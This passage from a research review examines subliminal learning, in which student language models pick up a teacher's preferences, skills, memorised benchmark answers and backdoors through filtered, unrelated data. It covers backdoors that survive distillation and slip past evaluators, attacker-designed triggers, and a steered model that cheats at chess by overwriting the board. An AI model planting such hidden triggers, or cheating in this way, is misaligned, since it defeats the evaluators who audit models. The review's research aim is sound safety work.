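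It also predicts that transfer will fail between models that represent things differently. Blank and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-7B student on numbers from a teacher based on OLMo-3-7B, an open model from another developer, and then swapped the two models' roles. The Qwen student named cats in 1.2% of answers, down from 2.0% before training, and its preferences for dogs and tigers also fell. The OLMo student's rate rose from 1.5% to 1.7% for cats and from 11.9% to 13.2% for dogs, but fell from 11.3% to 6.2% for tigers. Even within the Qwen2.5 family, training on the 7B teacher's numbers changed the cat rate by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points in students of four other sizes, compared with a rise of 65.7 points in a 7B student.

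Zhao and Zhong (2026) compare the explanations directly in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*. They took families of 30 traits, such as colours, and measured how much each teacher's numbers raised the probability of every trait in the family. They then checked which measurements, made without training a student, matched the pattern. The effect of steering with the teacher's vector correlated with the transfer at 0.35 to 0.81 across twelve settings. Two measures based on entangled tokens correlated at only −0.13 to 0.44. A third measure, which compared how two traits shift the probabilities of numbers, did nearly as well as steering, at 0.28 to 0.72. The numbers and the vector probably reflect the same process.

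In three quarters of Zhao and Zhong's cases, another trait increased more in the student than the teacher's own trait did. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". An evaluator who tests only for the exact trait may therefore miss much of what was transmitted.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a student sometimes acquires the topic of its teacher's preference but not the teacher's attitude to it. The experiments used a version of Qwen that processes both text and images. Students of a teacher that hated cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, about as often as students of a teacher that loved cats (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). The teacher's attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as a favourite in 65% of answers when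 their teacher loved it and 3% when their teacher hated it.

Their results also support the vector account. They averaged the change in a student's activations across text and added the resulting vector to the original model. This moved the model's representations of unrelated images towards the trait about twice as far as training had.

In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report contrary evidence from Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. When they steered the teacher with an animal's vector, the student's activations shifted in the same direction, but when they prompted the teacher instead, the student acquired the preference without that shift. However, they obtained their vector by asking the model to describe each animal, whereas Blank and colleagues measured the prompt's effect on the teacher just before it wrote numbers. A prompted teacher's student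 could therefore have learned the vector Blank and colleagues measured without shifting along Hadley and Gultepe's. It is harder to explain why Hadley and Gultepe failed when they tried to train a steering vector directly on a prompted teacher's numbers.

They also added the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student before the experiment. This made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. If the numbers had been linked to the animal through ordinary associations, noise should have weakened the signal. The result therefore suggests that accidental connections in the weights carry it. Hadley and Gultepe go further and compare the teacher to a random network, in which lions and tigers need not produce similar numbers. Zhao and Zhong's results are evidence against this comparison, because related traits tended to shift the numbers in similar ways.

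The vector account is also incomplete, since its proponents found that removing the student's vector left part of the preference in place. And it does not explain the digit experiment. When Blank and colleagues let the student adjust only its constant terms, which is equivalent to adding a steering vector, the student recognised digits no better than chance.

### Is it an artefact of low-rank fine-tuning?

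Most of these experiments on open models used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains a small addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA.$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices (unrelated to the slopes above), $\alpha$ sets the size of the addition, and the rank $r$ limits its complexity. Nief and colleagues varied the rank on Qwen2.5-7B and found that transfer was usually strongest at an intermediate rank and weak at lower and higher ones. They found no transfer when they trained all the weights, and concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA.

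They also found that the effect depends heavily on the system prompt. They trained their students with Qwen's default prompt, which describes the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the teacher's animal, first with that prompt and then with an empty one.

| Animal | Before training | Rank 8 | Best rank | Best rank, empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
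| Owl | 1.3% | 10.9% | 21.4% (rank 64) | 1.0% |
| Cat | 9.5% | 39.0% | 39.0% (rank 8) | 2.6% |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 22.8% | 71.9% (rank 128) | 7.9% |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 20.8% | 50.4% (rank 32) | 12.9% |

The rates were almost the same at every rank with the empty prompt, which suggests that training had little effect there. Nief and colleagues traced the preference to the word "Qwen" in the default prompt. Applying the LoRA addition only at that word restored most of the effect, while applying it everywhere else produced very little. The student had apparently learned to add something like a steering vector whenever it processed a familiar part of the prompt. This fits the account of Blank and colleagues, but it means that a student can have a trait that appears under one prompt but not another.

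The claim about rank has held up less well. Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need larger learning rates. *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank* reports that, with a tuned learning rate and more data, the preference passed to the student at every rank, and also when all the weights were trained. LoRA seems helpful but not necessary for the transfer.

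Studies also disagree about whether ordinary gradient descent can transmit a trait. Blank and colleagues found that it did not transmit preferences in language models, even when it reached the same training loss as Adam. They suggest that a few weights with very large gradients dominate its steps and mask the weak signal. Nief and colleagues got transfer with ordinary gradient descent, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this with the same settings.

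### Reproduction on open models

OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service that Cloud and colleagues used for their main experiments, so van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the animal experiment on open models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). They used ten animals and five training seeds, and confirmed the general finding on Qwen2.5-7B. They then tried other traits, another kind of data, and Mistral's Ministral 8B.

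Preferences for politicians passed more strongly than preferences for animals. A Qwen student trained on neutral numbers named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers, while one whose teacher favoured him did so in about 78%. Students of that teacher also refused fewer questions about politicians. Chess opening moves also transmitted preferences, though less well than numbers did. This comparison is rough because the teachers often wrote illegal moves, which the filter did not check for.

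Unexpectedly, Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that preferred those animals. Transfer was also stronger when the teacher could use only one or two digits per number instead of three, even though shorter numbers leave less room for a signal. Van der Weijden and colleagues suggest that shorter numbers concentrate the signal.

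A simple classifier could barely distinguish a panda-loving teacher's lists from neutral ones, scoring 0.53 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The lists may still carry a faint signal, which could add up because the student trains on 10,000 of them.

Training also made Qwen students less likely to give a valid answer when asked for a favourite animal. The original model gave one about 99% of the time, but students of animal-loving teachers did so only about half the time. Many of their other replies mentioned a preference, but not in the requested format. Rates based on one-word answers may therefore misrepresent what these students learned.

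Ministral showed almost no effect with any trait or either kind of data. Van der Weijden and colleagues infer from this that developers might be able to avoid the problem if someone finds out what makes Ministral different. But they trained all three models with rank-8 LoRA and a single learning rate. The result on Qwen depends heavily on the learning rate, the amount of data and the prompt, so Ministral may be resistant only under this setup.

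## Do skills, facts and triggered behaviours pass through unrelated data?

Skills and triggered behaviours can pass through unrelated data, at least when the student starts from the same model as the teacher. However, no student has matched its teacher. The evidence that facts pass through is good for one small, older model and weak for current ones.

The experiments with owls and cats left this question open because a student needs to learn very little to acquire a preference. Any language model can already talk about owls, and it only has to become more inclined to do so. Acquiring hazardous knowledge takes more than a change in inclination, since telling a model to love virology doesn't teach it any virology.

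### A function learned from word lists

*Beyond Owls* uses a made-up function to test something the student could not already do. The function is a tiny neural network with 420 random parameters that takes four whole numbers between −50 and 50 and returns four others. For example, given −4, −16, −3 and 25, it returns 5, 6, −3 and 3. No pretraining data could contain this function, so a language model can only learn it from examples.

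The team measured success by the share of the variance in the true answers that a model's predictions explain:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}.$$

Here $y_i$ is a true answer, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average answer. Perfect predictions score 100%, and always predicting the average scores 0%.

The teacher, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 with 35 billion parameters, learned the function from 50,000 examples. It then continued 250,000 short lists of words and answered 10,000 ordinary instructions. A filter removed every item that contained a digit or a word from the original task. The student started from the same Qwen model and trained on soft labels, which covered the teacher's 32 most probable tokens at each position. Soft labels can contain what the text leaves out, as the example of the Leeds data centre showed, so the team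 also removed digits, number words and words such as "minus" from them.

| Source of the predictions | Variance explained | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 92% | 1.05 |
| Student trained on soft labels | 38% | 3.73 |
| Linear formula fitted to the teacher's examples | 27% | 4.48 |
| Always giving the average answer | 0% | 5.46 |
| Student trained on sampled text | 0% | 5.88 |

The student trained on soft labels did better than the best linear formula, so it must have learned some of the function's nonlinear shape. But this was the best result of three. With two other random networks, the students explained 25% and 21% of the variance, less than the linear formulas (26% and 27%). Even these students had clearly learned something, since they got this far without training on any correct answers, while the formulas were fitted to 50,000. Each student also beat the formula on at least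 one of the four outputs.

The student trained on sampled text learned none of the function, but it always answered with four numbers separated by commas, as the teacher did. The original model did so on only 3 of 3,000 inputs. The format of an answer therefore seems to pass to the student much more easily than its content.

### Strengthening existing abilities

Training on sampled text alone improved a skill the model already had. The task was to count how often a letter occurs in a list of 11 to 13 unusual words, which the original Qwen model did correctly 27.3% of the time. The team fine-tuned a teacher on 39,600 such problems, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions, after removing anything about letters or spelling. The student's accuracy rose to 44.1%. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6%.

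The effect was larger when the team restricted low-rank fine-tuning of both teacher and student to the attention layers, which move information between tokens. That student reached 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for its teacher. The reason for the larger effect is unclear, and developers don't usually restrict fine-tuning this way. A student from a different model family, Nemotron, gained nothing from the first teacher's answers.

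If the difference between the two tasks holds generally, a student that already has some knowledge of hazardous biology would gain more from a knowledgeable teacher than a student that has none. But two tasks are too few to establish this, and letter counting is much simpler than the random function.

A third experiment used a game in which the model plays a chess engine so strong that the model can win only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. The original model, with 27 billion parameters, tried to cheat in 10.9% of games. The team used a steering vector to make a teacher that tried to cheat in every game. Students trained on soft labels for this teacher's lists of numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games and won 43.2%, while control students tried in at most 7.3%. Cheating takes many steps, but the model could already do it, so the students mainly picked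 up an inclination to cheat. This makes the result more like the owl result than the random function result.

### Where prompts and steering vectors fall short

According to Blank and colleagues, a student acquires a preference by learning a steering vector. If it acquires skills the same way, a suitable vector or system prompt should produce those skills in the original model.

No prompt came close. A prompt can direct an ability the model already has, but it is a poor way to supply a new one. The best prompt for letter counting, an instruction to keep a running tally, raised accuracy only to 29.8%. For the random function, a prompt with 128 worked examples gave an average error of 5.59, still slightly worse than always giving the average answer. Another prompt described the tiny network's design but not its parameters, which are needed to calculate the answer. Even with the parameters,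 the model would have to do nearly 400 multiplications before writing its first number.

The team then trained steering vectors directly on correct answers, an advantage the students never had. They added the best vector to one layer at the last token of the prompt.

| Test | Steering vector | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Function, whole-number inputs | 39% | 38% |
| Function, inputs halfway between whole numbers | 11% | 29% |
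| Function, inputs spelled out as words | −13% | 16% |
| Letter counting, counts from 0 to 10 | 48.8% | 59.8% |
| Letter counting, counts from 11 to 15 | 0.0% | 11.1% |

The vector matched the student on familiar inputs to the function but did much worse on unfamiliar ones. (A negative figure means that the predictions were worse than always giving the average.)

A likely reason is that a steering vector is the same for every question. The answer depends on the question, so the model must calculate it using abilities it already has, and the vector can only change how the model uses them. Over a limited range of inputs, some combination of those abilities may happen to approximate the function. Low-rank fine-tuning is more flexible because the change it makes to a layer's output can vary with the question.

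The results make it doubtful that the steering-vector account of preferences also explains skills. They don't refute the account of preferences, because the test covered one vector at one layer and one position, and several vectors together might do better.

### Memorised exam answers

The best evidence on facts, as opposed to functions or letter counting, comes from research into cheating on benchmarks. In *Data Laundering*, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024) asked whether a teacher that had memorised a test could raise its student's score without the student training on the test. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each.

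The teacher was a two-layer version of BERT, an early language model, and scored 95.45% on GPQA after training on its test questions. Distilling it into another two-layer BERT on 20,000 medical exam questions produced a student that scored 73.94% on GPQA. A student trained only on the correct answers to the medical questions scored 25.76%, about what guessing would give.

The medical questions might have overlapped with GPQA in subject matter, so the team also tested meaningless transfer data. When random characters replaced every question and option, a student still scored 48.99%. When one repeated letter replaced them, making all the questions identical, the score fell to 28.65%. The inputs therefore had to vary but didn't need to be meaningful. Knowledge was also passed on through repeated distillation using only soft labels, with each student teaching the next, and the fifth student scored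 72.22%.

These results agree with the random-label experiments of Behrens and Zdeborová, in which students recovered facts that the teacher could only have memorised. They also share some favourable conditions. The teacher was small, it had memorised only a few hundred answers, and the transfer data had the same multiple-choice format as the test. Newer models showed much less transfer. A Llama student with one billion parameters scored only 35.85% after distillation from a teacher that scored 100%, and the study does not report the student's score before distillation.

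### Four forms of distillation compared

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to current models and less informative data. It compared training on sampled text with training on soft labels, using either lists of numbers or answers to everyday questions from Dolly, a public dataset. Each student trained on 3,000 examples.

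The teachers were Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B, and the students were the same size or smaller and from the same families. Some teachers trained on GPQA questions, including all 198 in the test. Others trained on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but only on questions outside its test set. A third group had a backdoor that made them refuse any request containing a trigger. The table gives accuracy on the two tests and the refusal rate when the trigger was present.

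| Test and student | Teacher | Before | Numbers, sampled text | Numbers, soft labels | Dolly, sampled text | Dolly, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Qwen 1.7B | 56.6% | 24.2% | 27.3% | 26.3% | 27.3% | 29.8% |
| GPQA, Qwen 0.6B | 56.6% | 26.3% | 29.8% | 29.3% | 31.3% | 29.8% |
| GPQA, Gemma 4B | 64.6% | 29.3% | 31.3% | 28.8% | 35.9% | 35.9% |
| GPQA, Gemma 2B | 64.6% | 25.3% | 29.3% | 28.3% | 29.8% | 28.8% |
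| ARC, Qwen 1.7B | 80.6% | 73.7% | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.0% | 78.2% |
| ARC, Qwen 0.6B | 80.6% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 55.5% | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| ARC, Gemma 4B | 88.6% | 89.4% | 89.2% | 88.9% | 90.2% | 89.2% |
| ARC, Gemma 2B | 88.6% | 77.8% | 78.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% | 76.9% |
| Backdoor, Qwen 1.7B | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 9.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Backdoor, Qwen 0.6B | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
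| Backdoor, Gemma 4B | 100.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Backdoor, Gemma 2B | 100.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |

Mansurov and colleagues conclude that benchmark knowledge passes through all four forms of distillation, even through sampled lists of numbers. On GPQA the evidence for this is thin. With 198 questions and an accuracy near 27%, the standard error of a score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.27 \times 0.73}{198}} \approx 3.2 \text{ percentage points}.$$

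A typical gain of three points is about six questions, which is within one standard error. The largest gain, 6.6 points for Gemma 4B, is about thirteen questions.

Scores rose in 15 of the 16 GPQA comparisons, but the comparisons aren't independent. All four results for a student share the same starting score, so if that score was low by chance, the student would appear to improve in all four. Each result also comes from a single training run.

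Distillation on new data can change a model's score even if the teacher never trained on the test, so the gains need a control with such a teacher. The study includes this control only for Qwen 0.6B, which doesn't share its teacher's starting weights. On lists of numbers, the control student gained 2.0 points on GPQA. The benchmark teacher's student was only 1.5 points (three questions) ahead of it with sampled text and 1.0 point (two questions) ahead with soft labels. The differences were larger on Dolly, at 5.1 points with sampled text and 4.0 with soft labels.

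ARC provides better evidence because its 1,172 test questions reduce the standard error to about 1.5 points. Qwen 0.6B scored between 3.5 and 8.9 points above its control on ARC, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The student can't have acquired memorised answers to the test, because its teacher trained on other questions from the same collection. It may have become better at science questions, or only better at choosing among lettered options, since the teacher's training and the test used the same template. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because one student learned to write four numbers without learning the function. Training a teacher on ARC questions with scrambled answers would show how much of the gain comes from the format.

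Gemma students gained almost nothing on ARC. Their teacher scored 88.6% after training on ARC, slightly less than before, so it had no visible improvement to pass on. This is a simpler explanation than Mansurov and colleagues' suggestion that Gemma 4B had little room to improve. The Gemma results are therefore not evidence against transfer.

Training in this study updated all of the students' weights. So if the gains from lists of numbers are real, they are further evidence against Nief and colleagues' view that such transfer is an artefact of low-rank fine-tuning.

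### Do backdoors survive distillation?

The backdoor results are much clearer than the benchmark results. Students trained on sampled text refused no more often than the original models, while students trained on soft labels for Dolly had refusal rates of up to 85.5%. The transfer data contained no examples of the teacher refusing a triggered request.

The figures in the table are for a trigger that an attacker might design specifically to survive distillation. With three ordinary triggers, soft labels on Dolly produced refusal rates between 6.5% and 46%. The students refused in their own words, so when Mansurov and colleagues searched for the teacher's exact sentence, they measured a refusal rate of 0% for every student. They detected the refusals only when they used a second model to judge the meaning of the answers. Some students said the trigger must be a mistake in the request, which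 an evaluator could easily take for honest confusion.

Earlier work had found less transfer. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) distilled Llama 2 teachers on ordinary prompts. The teachers had six standard backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests, against its safety training. Every student responded to the trigger less than 6% of the time, although the same study showed that attackers can design backdoors that survive distillation. Refusal may be easier to transmit because chat models already do it.

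Sumit and colleagues also used refusals as the triggered behaviour, and found essentially no transfer in three model families when the transfer data contained no trigger. However, they counted only refusals in the teacher's exact words. The students in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* would also have scored zero by that measure, so the two studies may not conflict.

When the trigger appears in the transfer data, a student may learn the backdoor from the data rather than from the teacher. In one of the two conditions Sumit and colleagues tested, Llama and Gemma students learned it almost as well from 150 poisoned examples without a teacher. A backdoor in a student is evidence of inheritance only if a student trained on the same data without the teacher does not learn it.

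### Broad and conditional changes

Mansurov and colleagues propose a rule to explain why benchmark knowledge and backdoors behaved differently. Training on a benchmark is a broad change that slightly alters the teacher's outputs on every subject, including lists of numbers. A backdoor is a conditional change that alters the outputs only when the trigger is present, so the student can't learn it from data without the trigger.

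If a teacher's outputs on the transfer data are exactly those of a model without the backdoor, the backdoor cannot pass to the student, as the earlier comparison of two teachers shows. But a real backdoor may slightly change the teacher's outputs even when the trigger is absent, and *Beyond Owls* shows that a backdoor can pass through data that doesn't contain its trigger.

In that experiment, the teacher was a Qwen model with nine billion parameters that answered in French on 95.5% of prompts containing a woman's name and never on other prompts. Students trained on soft labels for about 90,000 lists of numbers, which contained no names and no French. They answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and 0.0% of prompts with men's names or no name. They also did so on 20.2% of prompts with names the teacher had never trained on. The students had therefore acquired the condition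 along with the behaviour, not just a general tendency to answer in French.

One version of the experiment suggests how this is possible. The team gave a teacher the same backdoor by adding a single steering vector to every prompt, including the requests for numbers. The model presumably already represented whether a prompt contained a woman's name, and the vector made its behaviour depend on that information. So the behaviour was conditional, but the change that produced it was always present and could affect the numbers. Transfer depends on how much a change affects the teacher's outputs on the transfer data, which can't be reliably judged from the visible behaviour.

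The rule may still hold as a tendency. A conditional change probably affects unrelated outputs less than a broad one does, so a student needs either soft labels or far more text to learn it. The steered teacher's student, trained on sampled text alone, needed about 3.4 million lists before it first answered in French. Its rate of French answers then peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%. Mansurov and colleagues used 3,000 lists, so they would probably have found nothing in sampled text even if it carried their backdoor. Their result therefore doesn't show that sampled text is safe.

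Sycophancy is a more natural conditional behaviour, because a sycophantic model differs from an honest one mainly when the user is wrong. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) left words of agreement and correction out of the training loss, and the student still acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect. The transfer data included the situations that bring out the behaviour, as the rule requires, so the result is compatible with the rule but doesn't test what happens without those situations.

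The French backdoor was also fragile. Its rate varied from 15.0% to 38.8% across three runs, and fell to 1% or less when the team applied the same low-rank fine-tuning to all layers instead of only the attention layers. The team had also kept only the half of the number lists most characteristic of the teacher, which an ordinary developer would have no reason to do. The experiment shows that such transfer can happen, but not how often in practice. It can also be hard to rule out. In some set-ups French became more probable after a woman's name, but the student never answered in French, so an evaluator who only read its answers would have found nothing.

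### Teachers that have unlearned

All of these teachers held active knowledge, as did those in the earlier soft-label experiments, so the results don't settle what a student would learn from a teacher that has undergone unlearning.

A student might learn a function that its teacher has unlearned. Unlearning is meant to be a conditional change that alters the model's outputs only on the forget domain. If it works as intended, a teacher that learned the random function and then unlearned it would continue lists of words almost exactly as it did before unlearning. The lists it produced before unlearning taught a student part of the function, so the new ones might too. The student could even acquire the function without the suppression, and so give answers that the teacher no longer gives.

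However, unlearning might disturb the faint traces in the word lists, or the student might also learn the suppression. Real unlearning methods also affect the model outside the forget domain.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of this with a language model. Lee and colleagues distilled unlearned teachers, but into fresh students and with transfer data that included the forget domain. *Recalling The Forgotten Class Memberships* (Sui, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the nearest other experiment with unlearned teachers, which used image classifiers. Plain distillation left students about as poor at labelling the forgotten images as their teachers, while further training steps recovered many of the labels. But the transfer data contained the forgotten images, and the teachers had kept other images of the same kinds, from which a student could work out many of the missing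 labels.

The random function would suit the missing experiment because no pretrained model knows it, whereas almost every pretrained model knows some biology. An experimenter could teach the function to a model, apply unlearning until its answers were no better than the average, and then distil the model on word lists into a copy of the original. A second student would need a teacher that went through the same unlearning but never learned the function. Fine-tuning both students on the function would then show whether the first learned it faster, even if neither could calculate it beforehand.

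## Do different starting weights stop the transfer?

Different starting weights usually weaken the transfer of a preference but don't reliably stop it. Early evidence suggested that they stopped it, but later experiments found preferences passing, often weakly, between models that differed in training data, size and architecture. None of these experiments used a teacher that had undergone unlearning, so they don't contradict the finding that fresh students mostly fail to inherit a suppressed capability.

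### Evidence that transfer needs a shared model

Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher's preferences passed to a student through lists of numbers when both had the same base model, but not when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model. The theorem about shared starting weights shows why sharing them helps. Hadley and Gultepe argue that it is also necessary, because separate pretraining on similar data would not give a student the same accidental links between an animal and certain numbers.

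In *Beyond Owls*, skill at counting letters also failed to pass from a Qwen teacher to a Nemotron student. After training on the teacher's answers, the student counted letters correctly 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.3% for a control student and 9.8% for the original Nemotron model. Direct training on letter counting raised Nemotron's accuracy to 80.9%, so the model could learn the task.

However, this comparison changed more than the starting weights. The test had eleven equally common answers, from 0 to 10, so guessing would score about 9.1%. Nemotron therefore had almost no ability to strengthen, while Qwen could already answer 27.3% of the questions before it learned from the same kind of teacher. That difference, rather than the starting weights, could explain the failure.

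Some early results suggested exceptions. Schrodi and colleagues reported a few modest cases of transfer through numbers between Gemma and Qwen models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers after training on a million lists from a Qwen teacher that favored cats, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. A Qwen student trained on the same lists named cats in 57–80% of answers. These were single runs, but smaller runs with two seeds showed the same gap. Many earlier experiments used only about 10,000 lists, which may be too few to reveal an effect as weak as the one in the Llama student.

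The data may carry a trait even when the trait fails to transfer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that approximately recovers a teacher's system prompt from the teacher's data, even when training on that data barely changes the student. The paper suggests that fine-tuning often misses a signal that is in the data.

### Changing one part of the model at a time

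Comparing GPT-4.1 with Qwen changes almost everything about the model at once. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied parts of the model separately, using two families of open research models, Pythia and OLMo.

A model's initialisation is the set of random weights with which its pretraining began, not the weights it has when distillation begins. Two models with the same initialisation end up with different weights if they train on different text, or on the same text in a different order. Only a student made from the teacher's base model begins distillation with the weights the teacher started from.

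Some of the released Pythia variants were supposed to differ from the original only in their initial weights. Tang and colleagues inspected the files and found that these variants had started from the same initial weights as the original, so the team pretrained replacements.

They fine-tuned each teacher to complete phrases such as "My favorite animal is the" with a chosen animal. The teacher then continued lists of numbers, and students trained on 10,000 of the filtered lists. For each training setting, they also trained a control student on lists from the teacher's base model, which did not have the preference. They then measured the probability that each student gave to the animal's name after new phrases of the same kind.

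Most combinations of settings produced little transfer between different models, and an average over all of them could hide a real effect in a few. Tang and colleagues therefore counted what they call exceedances. For each pair of models and each animal, they found the highest probability that any control student reached under any setting. A student counts as an exceedance if its own probability is higher still:

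$$p_{\text{student}} > \max_{\text{controls}} p_{\text{control}}.$$

Suppose the controls for one pair reach at most 2% for "dog", and a student trained on the dog-loving teacher's lists reaches 5%. That student counts as an exceedance because 5% is above the highest control. If the control with the same settings reached 1%, the student's gain is 4 percentage points.

To find out how many exceedances chance would produce, they randomly reassigned the "control" label among runs with the same settings 20,000 times. When both initialisation and data order differed, 5,010 of 26,879 students were exceedances, while 95% of the reassignments gave no more than 586. The table shows the main results. Gains are in percentage points and cover only the students that were exceedances.

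| What differs between teacher and student | Share of students that were exceedances | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: nothing (same model) | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia: data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia: initialisation | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia: initialisation and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo: nothing (same model) | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo: training corpus | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
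| OLMo: initialisation | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo: initialisation and corpus | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Size (Pythia 160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Transfer occurred in every condition, so it requires none of these shared properties, but it was far weaker between different models. When both initialisation and data order differed, fewer than one in ten students were exceedances with gains above 0.8 points. The smaller Pythia models originally gave these animals probabilities of about 0.1% to 1.2%, so a gain of that size could be large in relative terms, but a user would seldom notice it.

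For dogs alone, the median gain was 49.0 points within the same model, 5.6 when initialisation and data order differed, and 2.5 across architectures. The table shows a smaller gain for a different initialisation and data order (0.8 points) than for a different architecture (2.5) because the Pythia rows also include cats, lions and pigs, while the experiments across architectures used only dogs, the animal that transferred most strongly.

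A shared initialisation helped in Pythia, where students gained more when their teacher differed only in data order than when it differed in initialisation. In OLMo, sharing an initialisation made no detectable difference once the corpus had changed. Tang and colleagues also retrained a Pythia model with its original initialisation, data order and version of the training software, but on different hardware. Transfer between this copy and the original was only about as strong as between models with different data orders. Small numerical differences in pretraining apparently removed much of the advantage of a shared model.

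The strongest transfer between Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text, and developers would normally stop before that point. This damage alone doesn't explain the transfer, because the controls deteriorated similarly without acquiring the preference. OLMo students suffered very little damage.

Swapping the teacher and student could also change the result considerably. One retrained Pythia model passed its preference for dogs strongly to two others but acquired little from either when it was the student. With enough training, both students acquired a stronger preference than a student made from the teacher's own base model. A failure to transfer in one direction is therefore weak evidence about transfer in the other.

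### Are number frequencies enough?

Tang and colleagues next asked what in the lists carried the preference. They counted how often each number came first in a teacher's lists. They then replaced every number in lists written by the base model with one drawn at random according to those frequencies. The new lists preserved which numbers the teacher favoured, but no number depended on the prompt or the numbers before it.

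For four animals and three Pythia models, these artificial lists produced 40–92% as much transfer as the teacher's own lists. In four OLMo models, they produced 5–36% as much. Swapping the frequencies among numbers of the same length nearly eliminated the effect in five of six Pythia comparisons, so it mattered which numbers were frequent. Cloud et al. and Schrodi et al. had found that shuffling a teacher's numbers removed most of the transfer in larger chat models, so small base models may rely more on frequencies.

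The short lists these Pythia teachers wrote may also have favoured this result. They contained little more than one number on average, so there was hardly any order to destroy, while the artificial lists contained about ten. When Tang and colleagues cut the artificial lists to one number each, the share of dog transfer that remained in the original Pythia model fell from 62% to 29%.

In all these tests the student and teacher had the same base model, so the tests don't establish that frequencies carry a preference between different models. The comparison between families gives no particular reason to think they do. Frequencies explained less of the transfer in OLMo than in Pythia, yet exceedances between different models were more common in OLMo. This comparison is rough because the animals and training settings also differed between families.

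### Soft labels and the animal's name

The advantage of a shared model disappeared with soft labels. The teachers learned their preference from about 8,000 synthetic documents on other subjects that mentioned in passing, for example, that people love bears. The student then wrote continuations of ordinary text and was trained to match the teacher's full probabilities at each position. A filter excluded any continuation containing a word associated with animals.

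In all four Pythia conditions, every student gave the animal a higher probability than its control did, and same-model pairs did no better than others overall. The preference for bears also transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of models that differed in size or family, including models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and pairs from two generations of Qwen. All four failures occurred when a larger teacher was paired with the smallest student. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the student acquired a stronger preference than it did from a teacher made from its own base model.

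There is a simpler explanation for this result than subliminal learning, although it seems to remove the protection that different weights offer. The filter removed the word "bear" from the text but not from the teacher's probabilities, so a student could learn about bears from a sentence that doesn't mention them, as with the data centre in Leeds. This requires only that both models have a token for "bear" in their vocabularies, not an accidental link between a bear and a number.

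To test this, Tang and colleagues trained students on only the teacher's ten most probable tokens at each position, and removed 43 spellings of animal names from the loss. Transfer between copies of the same Pythia model fell sharply but remained above the control. Almost no transfer remained from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one, so most of the transfer between these two models depended on the animal names. The test of different models covered only one pair in one direction, and related words such as "cub" may explain some of the transfer that remained between copies of the same model.

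In this experiment, keeping only the most probable tokens could strengthen transfer, whereas Behrens and Zdeborová suggest that keeping only the most probable answers may block it. Students of the same Pythia model acquired the strongest preference with the top 5 to 30 tokens, not with the whole vocabulary. Words related to bears appeared among the teacher's ten most probable tokens over a hundred times as often as among its base model's, so shortening the list didn't remove them.

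Mansurov and colleagues' backdoor results fit this pattern, since the backdoor partly transferred through soft labels even when the student and teacher had different starting weights.

### What ordinary text can carry

Preferences also pass between model families through ordinary text, without soft labels. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that students from several families acquired a Gemma teacher's preferences when trained on its filtered answers to everyday requests. In one test, a Llama student named Ronald Reagan as its favourite in 74% of answers and a Qwen student in 96%, while control students never did.

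Text can carry more meaning than numbers can. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, an earlier post about this research, says the effect "isn't strictly subliminal". A teacher that favored the United Kingdom compared winter to a grey tweed cloak, and one that favored Catholicism compared homework to a crown of thorns. Any model trained on human writing can connect tweed with Britain, whatever its initial weights were.

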